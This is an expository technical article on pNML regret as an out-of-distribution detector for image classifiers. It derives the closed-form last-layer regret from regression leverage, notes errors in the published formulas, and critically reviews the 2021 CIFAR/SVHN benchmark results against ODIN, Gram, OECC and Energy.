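"Ordinary prediction" here means prediction by a single network with weights averaged over the last part of training. ACNML improved on it for VGG16 with either posterior, but not for the wide ResNet. The accuracies of these methods differed by less than one percentage point.

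### Does better calibration mean better detection?

Zhou and Levine test on altered images of known classes, which they call out-of-distribution. A rotated 4 or a blurred truck still has a correct label, so one can check whether the classifier's confidence was justified. Every label the classifier could give the bathroom photograph is wrong, so a calibrated classifier would have to give it zero confidence, which softmax cannot do.

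A badly calibrated score can still detect well, as softmax confidence did on noise in 2016, because a detector only has to rank inputs. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 50%, no better than chance, if its confidence is 0.9 on every image and it is right 90% of the time on both the original and the altered images.

Calibration is still somewhat related to out-of-distribution detection. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if accuracy falls from 93% on clean images to 50% on corrupted ones, average confidence must also fall by 43 points. Better calibration under severe corruption therefore widens the gap between the two averages, unless confidence on clean images falls by as much. But ACNML also lowers confidence on clean images, and the averages alone don't determine AUROC.

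One of Zhou and Levine's checks is closer to regret-based detection. On 1,000 upright and 1,000 randomly rotated digits, they compared the sum of refitted probabilities under ACNML with the sum after full refitting for five epochs. ACNML's sum was higher for almost all upright digits and, by a smaller margin, for most rotated ones. The approximation therefore raised regret more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what a detector needs. The higher sums also mean that ACNML was better calibrated on rotated digits because it was more cautious than the full refit, not because it imitated the refit closely. Zhou and Levine did not compute an AUROC from these sums.

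Work on other methods suggests that calibration is a poor guide to detection. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 uncertainty methods, not including ACNML, on ImageNet. Its OOD images were corrupted photographs, much like those in CIFAR-10-C. Across methods, its measures, which included ECE, mostly correlated with one another to some extent, but AUROC for OOD detection was the exception. Many rankings of methods also changed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) found that temperature scaling improved calibration on ID data but raised the AUROC of softmax confidence by at most 1% in its experiments.

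### Later shortcuts

Other researchers have since used fast approximations of pNML for purposes besides detection. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used meta-learning to train a network that could be refit quickly, and used its conservative predictions as rewards to help simulated robots explore.

Bibas's thesis drops the optimization altogether. His method draws a set of networks by randomly switching off units (dropout), and for each possible label it picks the network that best fits the new examples. He used the resulting regret for active learning, which means choosing which images a person should label next. In one test, half of the unlabeled images were MNIST digits and half were clothing, and labeling the clothing was wasted effort. The regret method reached 85% accuracy after 73 labels, compared with 83 labels for BALD, a standard Bayesian method, and 145 for random choice.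 On a similar CIFAR-10 test, it also selected fewer OOD images than the other methods. This is indirect evidence that an approximate regret can help to avoid OOD images. However, the method had access to the unlabeled test images and chose whatever would most reduce regret on them, which a detector that scores one image at a time cannot do.

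## A closed-form regret for the last layer

Influence functions and ACNML still need at least one gradient for every label. In 2021, Bibas and colleagues derived a formula that needs neither gradients nor refitting. It uses the trained network's class probabilities and one number that measures how unusual the embedding's direction is. That number depends on the embedding's leverage, a quantity from linear regression, where the refitting procedure has an exact solution.

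### Leverage in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$ as $x^\top\theta$. Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *A New Look at an Old Problem*, derived its pNML learner. Their model class contains every weight vector $\theta$, with Gaussian noise of a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ around the prediction. Let the rows of $X$ be the $N$ training inputs, $\hat\theta$ the least-squares weights, and $\hat y=x^\top\hat\theta$ the prediction for a new input. The leverage of that input is

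$$\ell=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$$

Now add the new input to the training set with some label $y$. A standard method called recursive least squares gives the refitted weights without another pass through the old data:

$$\theta'=\hat\theta+\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x}{1+\ell}\,(y-\hat y)$$

Multiplying both sides by $x^\top$ shows that the refit moves the prediction at $x$ a fraction $s=\ell/(1+\ell)$ of the way from the old prediction $\hat y$ to the new label $y$, so the new prediction is $\hat y+s\,(y-\hat y)$.

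For example, suppose there is one feature, no intercept, and three training inputs of 1, 2 and 2, so that $X^\top X=9$. A new input of 1 has a leverage of 1/9 and an $s$ of 0.1. A new input of 6 has a leverage of 4 and an $s$ of 0.8. If we refit after adding one of these inputs with a label 10 above its prediction, that prediction rises by 1 for the input of 1 and by 8 for the input of 6.

The genie's remaining error is $(y-\hat y)/(1+\ell)$, so the density it gives to the label $y$ is

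$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2(1+\ell)^2}\right)$$

As a function of $y$, this curve is as high as the original bell curve but $1+\ell$ times as wide. Its area is therefore $1+\ell$, and the regret is $\Gamma=\log(1+\ell)$. In the example, the regret is 0.11 nats for the input of 1 and 1.61 nats for the input of 6. Unlike in classification, the regret has no upper limit, because the label can be any number.

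The pNML prediction has the same mean as the least-squares prediction but a standard deviation of $(1+\ell)\sigma$. (The 2019 paper describes the variance as growing by this factor, but its formula applies the factor to the standard deviation.) Classical theory, which assumes independent Gaussian noise, gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\ell}\,\sigma$ for a new observation. At a leverage of $\ell = 4$, the standard deviation is $5\sigma$ under pNML and about $2.2\sigma$ under the classical formula.

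With several features, leverage depends on direction. If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$ and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues, then

$$\ell=\sum_i\frac{(u_i^\top x)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along its eigenvector. A new input has low leverage if it points in a direction where the training inputs have large components, and high leverage if they have almost none there. The leverages of the training inputs add up to the number of features, so with 50,000 training images and 512 features they average about 0.01.

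Bibas and colleagues illustrated this by fitting polynomials to random points between −1 and 1. With a quadratic through three points, regret was low near the points and rose with distance from them. A ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda I$ to $X^\top X$, lowered the regret everywhere. They also fitted a degree-ten polynomial, which has 11 coefficients, to ten points with a very small penalty. Near the points, its predictions were about as accurate as a cubic's, and its regret was also low. They concluded that even a model with more parameters than training examples can predict well for inputs in a "learnable space", where the eigenvalues are large.

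### From leverage to class probabilities

In a classifier, the last layer plays the role of the regression, and $x$ is now the embedding. The layer has a weight vector $\theta_i$ for each class $i$, and the trained model gives that class the probability $p_i$. In 2021, Bibas and colleagues adapted an update rule that Zhuang and colleagues had published a year earlier for training networks one layer at a time. For an added example with the assumed label $c$, the rule changes the weight vector of class $c$ to

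$$\theta_c'=\theta_c+v\,(t_c-\theta_c^\top x)$$

where $t_c$ is the logit that the refit aims for. The vector $v$ has two forms. If $x$ lies in the span of the training embeddings, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them, $v$ is $(X^\top X)^{-1}x/(1+\ell)$, as in regression. If $x$ has a part $x_\perp$ at right angles to all of them, $v$ is $x_\perp/\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$. The prediction moves by the fraction $s=x^\top v$ of the gap, so

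$$s=\begin{cases}\ell/(1+\ell) & \text{inside the training span}\\ 1 & \text{outside it}\end{cases}$$

The genie chooses the target $t_c$ to give label $c$ a probability of 1. Let $S=\sum_j e^{\theta_j^\top x}$ be the softmax denominator. For a given $S$, a probability $p$ corresponds to the logit $\log p+\log S$, so $t_c=\log S$. The current logit is $\log p_c+\log S$, so the gap is $-\log p_c$, which is the log-loss of the assumed label. The logit therefore rises by $s$ times this loss.

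Raising one logit by $-s\log p_c$ multiplies the odds of that class by $p_c^{-s}$:

$$\frac{g_c}{1-g_c}=\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,p_c^{-s}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad g_c=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_c^{\,s}(1-p_c)}$$

For instance, a label with probability 0.04 has odds of 1 to 24. With $s=0.5$, the odds increase by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.04}=5$, so the refitted probability is 5/29, or about 0.17.

As in every version of pNML, the regret is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities over all labels:

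$$\Gamma=\log\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_i^{\,s}(1-p_i)}$$

When $s$ is small, as it is for most ID images, the formula is close to a simple product:

$$\Gamma\approx s\sum_{i=1}^{C}p_i(1-p_i)(-\log p_i)$$

The sum on the right resembles softmax entropy, except that each term has an extra factor of $1-p_i$. The score therefore roughly multiplies how unusual the embedding is by how uncertain the classifier is. Unlike softmax confidence, the sum also depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. With 100 classes and a softmax confidence of 0.9, the sum is 0.22 if one other class gets the remaining 0.1 and 0.70 if the other 99 classes share it equally.

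Regret was low in two empty corners of the iris plot because the uncertainty factor was close to zero there. Bibas and colleagues also plotted two classes that overlapped, so that the top probability stayed below 0.7 everywhere. The uncertainty factor hardly varied in this plot, so regret mostly followed leverage. Regret was low around the training data, including the region where the classes mixed, and high at the edges of the plot.

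### Computing the score for a trained network

1. Pass the training images through the network once, collect their embeddings, and scale each to length 1. These are the rows of $X$.
2. Compute $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, or a pseudoinverse if the matrix has no inverse, and store it.
3. For a test image, take the embedding, scaled to length 1, and the class probabilities.
4. Compute $\ell$ and then $s$.
5. Put $s$ and the probabilities into the formula for $\Gamma$, and flag the image if the result is above a threshold.

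With 512 features, the stored matrix has 512 × 512 entries, so computing an image's leverage takes about a quarter of a million multiplications, far fewer than running the network. Steps 1 and 2 don't use the training labels, which affect the score only through the trained network.

Bibas and colleagues added the scaling, which is not part of the derivation, because they had found, as Pearce and colleagues had, that OOD embeddings were shorter than ID embeddings. Leverage grows with the square of an embedding's length, so halving the length quarters the leverage. Without scaling, short OOD embeddings would look more familiar than they should. But if OOD embeddings are shorter, length helps to identify them, and scaling removes that information from the leverage.

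### A worked example

Suppose the training set has 1,000 embeddings with two features each, all of length 1, and

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}990&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The two diagonal entries add up to 1,000 because every embedding has length 1. Nearly all the squared length lies along the first axis. A test embedding of (1, 0) has a leverage of 1/990 and an $s$ of 0.001. A test embedding of (0, 1) has a leverage of 1/10 and an $s$ of 0.091. The regret then depends on the class probabilities:

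| Class probabilities | Regret in direction (1, 0) | Regret in direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.00035 | 0.031 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.00022 | 0.021 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.000007 | 0.0009 |

In each row, softmax confidence is the same for both directions, but regret is roughly 90 to 125 times higher in the unusual one, so regret adds information about how unusual the direction is.

The last row also shows a weakness, because an image whose embedding points in the unusual direction has a regret of only 0.0009 when its top probability is 0.999. That is higher than any value in the familiar direction, but real ID embeddings do not all point exactly along the first axis. An embedding tilted 10 degrees from that axis, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, also has a regret of 0.0009. Such a tilt is not rare, since the squared components along the second axis average 0.01 in the training set,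 equivalent to a tilt of about 6 degrees. A threshold low enough to catch the very confident error would also flag many ordinary images, so in practice the detector could miss the error.

### Checking the formula at its limits

As $s$ approaches 0, each refitted probability approaches the original one, so their sum approaches 1 and the regret approaches zero, as the 2021 paper states.

The paper also states that regret decreases as the training set grows. For a fixed embedding and fixed probabilities, adding training data cannot raise the regret, and lowers it only if the new examples have some component in that embedding's direction. If the training set in the example doubles and $X^\top X$ becomes diag(1980, 20), the regret of (0, 1) with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 falls from 0.021 to 0.011. If the 1,000 new embeddings all equal (1, 0) instead, the regret stays at 0.021.

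At the other limit, $s=1$, each term of the sum becomes

$$\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_i(1-p_i)}=\frac{1}{2-p_i}$$

The paper prints $1/(2-p_i^2)$ instead, and Bibas repeats it in his thesis. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct sum gives a regret of 0.36, while the printed one gives 0.29. The mistake is only in the remark and does not affect scores computed from the full formula.

Another remark is that if an input is far from the decision boundary, so that one label has probability 1, the regret is zero "no matter in which subspace the test vector lies". This is true for any $s$ below 1, although the regret may fall slowly as that probability approaches 1. With $s=0.9$ and probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the regret is still 0.29. The remark is false at $s=1$, because the label with probability 1 contributes 1 to the sum and each of the others contributes 1/2. The regret then approaches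 $\log\frac{C+1}{2}$, which is 0.41 for two classes.

This is also the highest value the formula can give, because regret rises with $s$, and $s$ cannot exceed 1. The lowest value at $s=1$ occurs when all the classes are equally likely:

| Classes | Lowest regret at $s=1$ | Highest regret at $s=1$ | $\log C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 1.661 | 1.705 | 2.303 |
| 100 | 3.917 | 3.922 | 4.605 |

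The score therefore never reaches $\log C$, the maximum for an exact refit in a class of models that can fit any label. In an appendix, Bibas and colleagues plot the two-class regret, divided by $\log 2$, for values of $s$ above 6, where it can approach 1. No embedding can produce an $s$ that large, and for possible values of $s$ the curves cannot rise above 0.58.

The table also shows that the classifier's probabilities barely affect the regret at $s=1$, especially with many classes. A confident prediction raises the regret slightly there, but lowers it at small $s$.

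### Outside the training span

Even a tiny component of an embedding outside the training span, perhaps from a feature that was zero for every training image, makes $s$ jump to 1, however familiar the rest of the embedding is. By contrast, Bibas and Feder's upper bound on the regret of norm-constrained regression equals the ordinary $\log(1+\ell)$ when the outside component is zero and rises gradually as that component grows.

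A small ridge penalty would also remove the jump. With $\lambda=0.01$, an outside component of length 0.01 adds $0.01^2/0.01=0.01$ to the leverage, and one of length 0.1 adds 1. The 2019 regression paper used such a penalty when $X^\top X$ had no inverse.

Software can treat inputs outside the span of the training embeddings very differently from the theory. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.pnml* implements a version of the detector in PyTorch-OOD, an open-source library that marks the module as AI-coded. The code computes leverage with a pseudoinverse and always sets $s=\ell/(1+\ell)$, with no separate case for these inputs. A pseudoinverse gives zero weight to directions absent from the training data, so an embedding entirely outside the span would get a leverage and regret of 0, the same score as a perfectly familiar input. The problem does not arise if the training embeddings span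 the whole feature space, so it is worth checking the rank of $X$ before using the code.

### Gaps between the derivation and the detector

The formula is exact for the update rule, but that rule differs from an ordinary refit, most basically in its loss. Networks usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the log-loss summed over the training set. Bibas and colleagues instead derived the genie from a squared-error objective that penalizes the gap between 1 and the probability of the true label. They show that this amounts to log-loss under a Gaussian model class, but the last layer of a pretrained classifier was not fitted that way.

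The update also measures its error in logits instead of probabilities. *Learning from the Kernel and the Range Space* and its companion paper, *Gradient-Free Learning Based on the Kernel and the Range Space*, had already done this in 2018. The companion paper shows that such a solution is a least-squares fit and extends it to networks whose activation function has an inverse. Softmax has no unique inverse, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bibas and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the denominator $S$ at its value before the update. But raising a logit increases the denominator, so even a full step to the target does not bring the probability to 1. A label that starts at a probability of 0.1 reaches only $1/(2-0.1)=0.53$. In his thesis, Bibas acknowledges that the update is a step toward the best fit for the enlarged training set and not the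 exact solution.

Using squared error instead of cross-entropy makes a large difference for accurate classifiers. In the leverage formula, how much a training embedding constrains the refit depends only on its length and direction. Under cross-entropy, images that the classifier already labels with near certainty barely constrain the refit, as with the Hessian in the influence-function method. An exact refit of the last layer could therefore move much further than $s$ suggests. If the training classes remain separable after the new point is added with either label, and no penalty limits the weights, refitting with each label can push that label's probability toward 1. The squared-error step prevents this, so the approximation also helps keep the score informative.

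Another reason the closed form's refitted probabilities are too low is that its update changes only one logit. A cross-entropy refit that added an image labeled "cat" would raise the "cat" logit and also lower the others.

The closed-form method refits only the last layer, whereas *Deep pNML* also refitted the last residual block. Because the earlier layers stay frozen, the closed-form method cannot correct the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues described.

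The pNML theorem still partly holds after these changes. Its equalizer argument works for any positive refitted probabilities, so $\Gamma$ is still the smallest possible worst-case regret relative to a genie that takes this one step. However, that genie is weaker than the best model in the class.

The final gap is a mismatch between the formula's two inputs. The written description of the method scales the embeddings to length 1 but uses the trained model's class probabilities, which come from the unscaled embeddings. PyTorch-OOD instead feeds the scaled embeddings to the last layer and computes new probabilities. Scaling divides the logits by the embedding's original length (if the layer has no bias), so the new probabilities are less extreme.

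This choice can change how the same images are ranked, so results from one version do not automatically apply to the other. Suppose the test embeddings in the worked example originally had a length of 5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then become 0.61 and 0.39, and probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 become 0.80 and 0.20. The regret of the very confident error in direction (0, 1) rises from 0.0009 to 0.027, which would make it much easier to catch because no image in direction (1, 0) can score above 0.0004. In this version, the classifier's confidence has less influence and the ranking depends mostly on leverage.

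### Leverage and Mahalanobis distance

Leverage is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the center of a set of data, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its square is

$$D^2(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

With a single feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the mean. If the training inputs have a mean of zero, then $\Sigma=X^\top X/N$ and the leverage is $D^2/N$. If the mean is not zero but the regression includes an intercept (an extra feature that always equals 1), the leverage is $(1+D^2)/N$. In both cases, the linear-regression regret $\log(1+\ell)$ ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance.

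The 2021 detector neither subtracts the mean nor adds a constant feature. Its leverage therefore measures distance from the origin, and an embedding has the same leverage as its exact opposite. In the worked example, the training embeddings could all lie near (1, 0), or half could lie there and the other half near (−1, 0). The matrix $X^\top X$ can be identical in both cases, so a test embedding of (−1, 0) has a leverage of 0.001 either way. Its Mahalanobis distance from the data would be large in the first case. Many networks apply a ReLU before the last layer, so their embeddings contain no negative values and exact opposites cannot occur.

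A well-known OOD detector, proposed by Lee and colleagues in 2018, uses the Mahalanobis distance differently from leverage. According to Bibas and colleagues, it measures how far an input's features at intermediate layers are from the distribution of each class, then uses a logistic regression trained on these distances to classify the input as OOD or not. Leverage pools all the classes into one matrix without using their labels.

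Pooling can hide a gap between classes. Suppose 500 training embeddings from one class equal (1, 0) and 500 from another equal (0, 1). An embedding halfway between the two directions has a leverage of 0.002, the same as the training embeddings, even though no training image lies near it. A distance from the class centers would reveal the gap. The regret score can still differ because it also depends on the class probabilities. If the classifier gives the halfway point 50:50 and the training embeddings 99:1, the regret is 0.0007 for the halfway point and 0.0001 for the training embeddings. If the classifier also gave the halfway point 99:1, the regrets would be equal.

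## The 2021 image benchmarks of the last-layer regret

Bibas and colleagues tested the closed-form regret on 74 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They used three convolutional networks for 66 of the pairs, with 25 on DenseNet-100, 25 on ResNet-34 and 16 on WideResNet-40. For the remaining eight pairs, the ID set was ImageNet-30, a selection of 30 ImageNet classes.

### The test images

For DenseNet-100 and ResNet-34, the ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Most of the OOD sets follow Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. CIFAR images are 32×32 pixels, so larger photographs have to be reduced to that size. For LSUN scenes and TinyImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs in 200 classes, Liang and colleagues either took a random 32×32 patch of each photograph ("crop") or shrank the whole photograph ("resize"). They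 also shrank iSUN scenes.

Two further OOD sets contain only noise. In one, every pixel value is a random number between 0 and 1. In the other, each value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, clipped to the same range, which sets about 62% of the values to exactly 0 or 1.

Of the 50 pairs for these two networks, 12 use noise, 18 use shrunken photographs and 12 use cropped patches. The other eight combine house numbers and CIFAR photographs, with either one as the in-distribution set.

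### ODIN, Gram, OECC and Energy

The paper compares regret with softmax confidence and four stronger detectors. Two of these four work on an ordinary trained network, and the other two change, or can change, how the network is trained.

**ODIN**, the method of Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ and shifts each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top softmax probability. The score is the top softmax probability after both changes. Without the pixel shift, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.936 at $T=1$ and 0.334 at $T=1000$. At the higher temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. ODIN needs no retraining, but Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD set.

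**Gram**, from Sastry and Oore's *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), measures how strongly the features in each layer occur together and compares the results with the ranges found among training images of the predicted class. If the training range for one pair of features is 2 to 4, a value of 5 adds (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25 to that layer's deviation. Gram uses the training images to find these ranges and a small ID validation set to put the layers on a common scale. It needs no OOD images.

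**OECC** (outlier exposure with confidence control) is a training method that Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It adds two terms to the loss. One pulls the average confidence on ID images toward the training accuracy, and the other pulls every class probability toward $1/K$ on a separate collection of outlier images. The method therefore needs outlier data, but not from the OOD test sets. A post-hoc detector such as Gram can then run on the trained network.

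**Energy** scores an input by $-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and a lower value means a more familiar input. The logits (4, 1, 0) have an energy of −4.07. Adding 10 to each logit lowers the energy to −14.07 but leaves softmax confidence unchanged. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) describes a post-hoc version, which needs no extra data, and a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning penalizes ID images with energy above one limit and outlier images with energy below another. The outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web.

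The 2021 tables list two figures for each detector, one for the detector alone and one marked "+pNML". For softmax confidence, "+pNML" means that the score is the same network's regret instead of its largest probability. For the other four, it means that the detector is combined with regret, so the figure does not show how well regret works alone. With OECC, the combination also benefits from whatever the network learned from the outlier images.

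The same is probably true of Energy. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) reran the published weights of the fine-tuned Energy network and found AUROCs from 70.9% to 96.8% on four OOD sets, close to the 2021 paper's Energy results for CIFAR-100. Nobody can repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed, because it used 80 Million Tiny Images, which is no longer available. Regret itself needs no extra data, as Bibas and colleagues emphasize, but some of the highest scores in their tables come from networks trained with extra data.

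### Regret against softmax confidence

The size of the gain depends heavily on the network. The table shows two of the pairs, with all values in percent.

| ID set | OOD set | Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, regret | TNR at 95% TPR, softmax | TNR at 95% TPR, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (resized) | DenseNet-100 | 71.6 | 97.4 | 17.3 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (resized) | ResNet-34 | 77.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 | 31.8 |
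| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | DenseNet-100 | 89.9 | 98.4 | 40.4 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ResNet-34 | 89.9 | 95.1 | 32.2 | 69.1 |

Regret outperforms softmax confidence in every row. On DenseNet, softmax confidence is a nearly useless detector for CIFAR-100, while regret is a good one. On ResNet-34, regret still misses about two of every three TinyImageNet images, even though softmax confidence does slightly better on that network than on DenseNet.

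Gaussian noise shows the same contrast. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, softmax confidence flags none of the noise images on either network at 95% TPR. Regret flags all of them on DenseNet but only 13.7% on ResNet-34. As with the iris flowers, an input far from the training data does not necessarily have a high regret.

The embeddings may explain part of the difference. Bibas and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of the training embeddings, which determine leverage. The scale of the DenseNet plot goes down to $10^{-18}$, but that of the ResNet plot only to $10^{-4}$. DenseNet may therefore offer more directions in which an OOD image can stand out, though nobody has tested this. Eigenvalues as small as $10^{-18}$ could also be rounding errors, in which case the results may depend on how the software inverts the matrix.

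The plots also differ by training set. For SVHN, nearly all of the squared length lies along the first 50 directions, after which the eigenvalues drop by a factor of about 1,000. The eigenvalues for CIFAR-100 are the most evenly spread, which makes sense for 100 varied classes. With DenseNet, regret helped most on CIFAR-100, even though having fewer empty directions might be expected to reduce its benefit. This was partly because softmax confidence had left so much room for improvement.

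### The headline gains

The last-layer regret's largest AUROC gain over softmax confidence is 69.4 points, from 30.6% to 100%, on DenseNet with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and Gaussian noise as the OOD set.

That baseline is unusually low. Liang and colleagues had trained a DenseNet of the same design on CIFAR-100, and its softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 81.8% on Gaussian noise prepared in the same way. A perfect detector could have gained only 18.2 points on that network. On shrunken TinyImageNet photographs, the two DenseNets had almost the same softmax AUROC, 70.4% and 71.6%. The 25.8-point gain on TinyImageNet is therefore a much better guide to how much regret improves detection.

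The paper's abstract instead reports an improvement of "up to 15.6%" over recent leading methods. This figure is the gain over Energy, in AUROC points, on a single pair. On two of the pairs, adding regret to Energy lowers the AUROC.

### Gains over stronger detectors

The gains from adding regret shrink quickly as the original detector improves. The next table averages the TNRs that Bibas and colleagues reported, excluding the two noise sets. Each cell gives the share of OOD images that the detector flags alone and then with regret, at 95% TPR.

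| ID set | Network | Softmax | ODIN | Gram | OECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100 | 21.2 → 78.7 | 48.3 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 93.1 | 91.4 → 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 19.5 → 33.7 | 48.6 → 51.8 | 86.6 → 90.4 | 91.5 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | 56.5 → 90.0 | 86.9 → 91.4 | 96.5 → 98.4 | 98.6 → 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 43.3 → 74.0 | 71.6 → 83.4 | 97.1 → 98.9 | 99.0 → 99.7 |
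| SVHN | DenseNet-100 | 75.0 → 89.1 | 73.3 → 92.7 | 92.2 → 96.2 | 99.6 → 100 |
| SVHN | ResNet-34 | 77.4 → 86.3 | 79.4 → 89.8 | 95.0 → 98.8 | 99.4 → 99.9 |

Adding regret to Gram or OECC raises the average by less than five points in every row, partly because of a ceiling effect. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, Gram alone misses 11.3% of the OOD images, and adding regret lowers this to 6.9%, removing about four in ten misses. AUROC has even less room to improve, since Sastry and Oore had already reported 99.3% for Gram on resized LSUN with that network.

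The second figure in the softmax column is for regret alone, so it can be compared with Gram alone, a comparison that the "+pNML" format tends to obscure. Regret alone has a lower average than Gram alone in all six rows. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, it flags 33.7% of the OOD images on ResNet-34, compared with 86.6% for Gram. Regret alone beats Gram alone on only four of the 50 pairs, by 5.9 points on one and by about one point or less on the rest. Regret is much simpler, though, because it uses only the last layer and needs no validation set, whereas Gram keeps minimum and maximum values for every class and layer.

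ODIN provides the clearest exceptions to the overall pattern. It flags more OOD images alone than with regret on four pairs:

| ID set | OOD set | Network | TNR, ODIN | TNR, ODIN with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | ResNet-34 | 45.4 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (resized) | ResNet-34 | 45.5 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (resized) | ResNet-34 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (resized) | DenseNet-100 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

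Bibas and colleagues mention six such cases, but their tables and plots show only these four. They may also be counting cases from detection accuracy, which is the average of the shares of ID and OOD images classified correctly, taken at the threshold where that average is highest. ODIN alone leads on that measure for two more pairs, both with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and cropped photographs. All these leads are 1.3 points or less, and the researchers point out that the combination does better at most other thresholds.

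ODIN's results also vary a lot between papers. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, Sastry and Oore reported that ODIN flagged 23.2% of resized LSUN images, about half the 45.5% in the table above. The two papers' softmax confidence results for the same pair are close (18.8% and 18.4%), so the discrepancy probably comes from the choice of $T$ and $\varepsilon$. Because these settings can change ODIN's result by 22 points, a one-point gain or loss against it means little.

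### Which images regret catches and Gram misses

Cropped LSUN scenes are among the OOD sets where combining regret with Gram helps most. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Gram alone flags 65.3% of them and regret alone flags 65.7%, but the combination flags 76.3%. Each score must therefore catch some images that the other misses.

For this pair, Bibas and colleagues picked the threshold for each score that best separated the ID images from the OOD images, which was 0.0017 for the Gram score and 0.0024 for the regret. At these thresholds, the regret detected 473 OOD images that the Gram score missed, while the Gram score detected only 76 that the regret missed. The 473 images have feature correlations that look normal for their predicted class, but their regret is higher because their last-layer features point in an unusual direction, their prediction is uncertain, or both.

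The threshold of 0.0024 nats is tiny compared with the highest regret the formula can give for 100 classes, about 3.9 nats. At the threshold, the refitted probabilities sum to 1.0024. If the classifier splits its prediction 0.9 to 0.1 between two classes, a leverage of 0.011 is enough to reach the threshold, which is not far above the average leverage of a training image. In this test, the detector therefore separated two groups of small regrets rather than detecting images that the network could fit to any label.

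Adding regret also reduced the number of ID test images wrongly rejected, from 1,205 of 10,000 with Gram alone at its best threshold to 891. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to higher scores for OOD images and say the scores of ID images changed little. Judging by their counts, though, the improvement seems more evenly split, since the combination caught a net 397 more OOD images and wrongly rejected 314 fewer ID images.

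### Artifacts in the resized images

The shrunken photographs are easier to detect than they should be because poor shrinking leaves jagged, noisy pixels that CIFAR photographs lack. A detector can succeed by using this noise instead of the content of the scene.

*CSI* (2020), a paper on a different detection method, demonstrated this with a score that involves no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels and measures how far the total is from the average for the training images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the results were:

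| OOD set | AUROC of the smoothness score (%) |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized version | 95.7 |
| TinyImageNet, original resized version | 90.5 |
| SVHN | 85.9 |
| LSUN, properly resized | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, properly resized | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 |

This crude score does as well on the original resized LSUN images as the softmax confidence of a DenseNet, for which Liang and colleagues reported 95.4%, but it does no better than guessing on properly resized scenes. The replacement images are different photographs, so resizing may not account for the entire drop, but it is hard to see what else could explain so much of it.

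*Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also noted unintended artifacts in the released versions of both sets. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the original LSUN photographs with several interpolation methods and tested some of the best detectors on each version. Nearest-neighbor interpolation, which copies single pixels instead of blending them, produced the images most similar to the benchmark's and gave unusually low error rates.

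Even careful resizing of large photographs can leave a trace. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank web images to 224×224 pixels, enlarged them again, and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these difference images identified an image's source collection with 88% to 89% accuracy, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on the images themselves.

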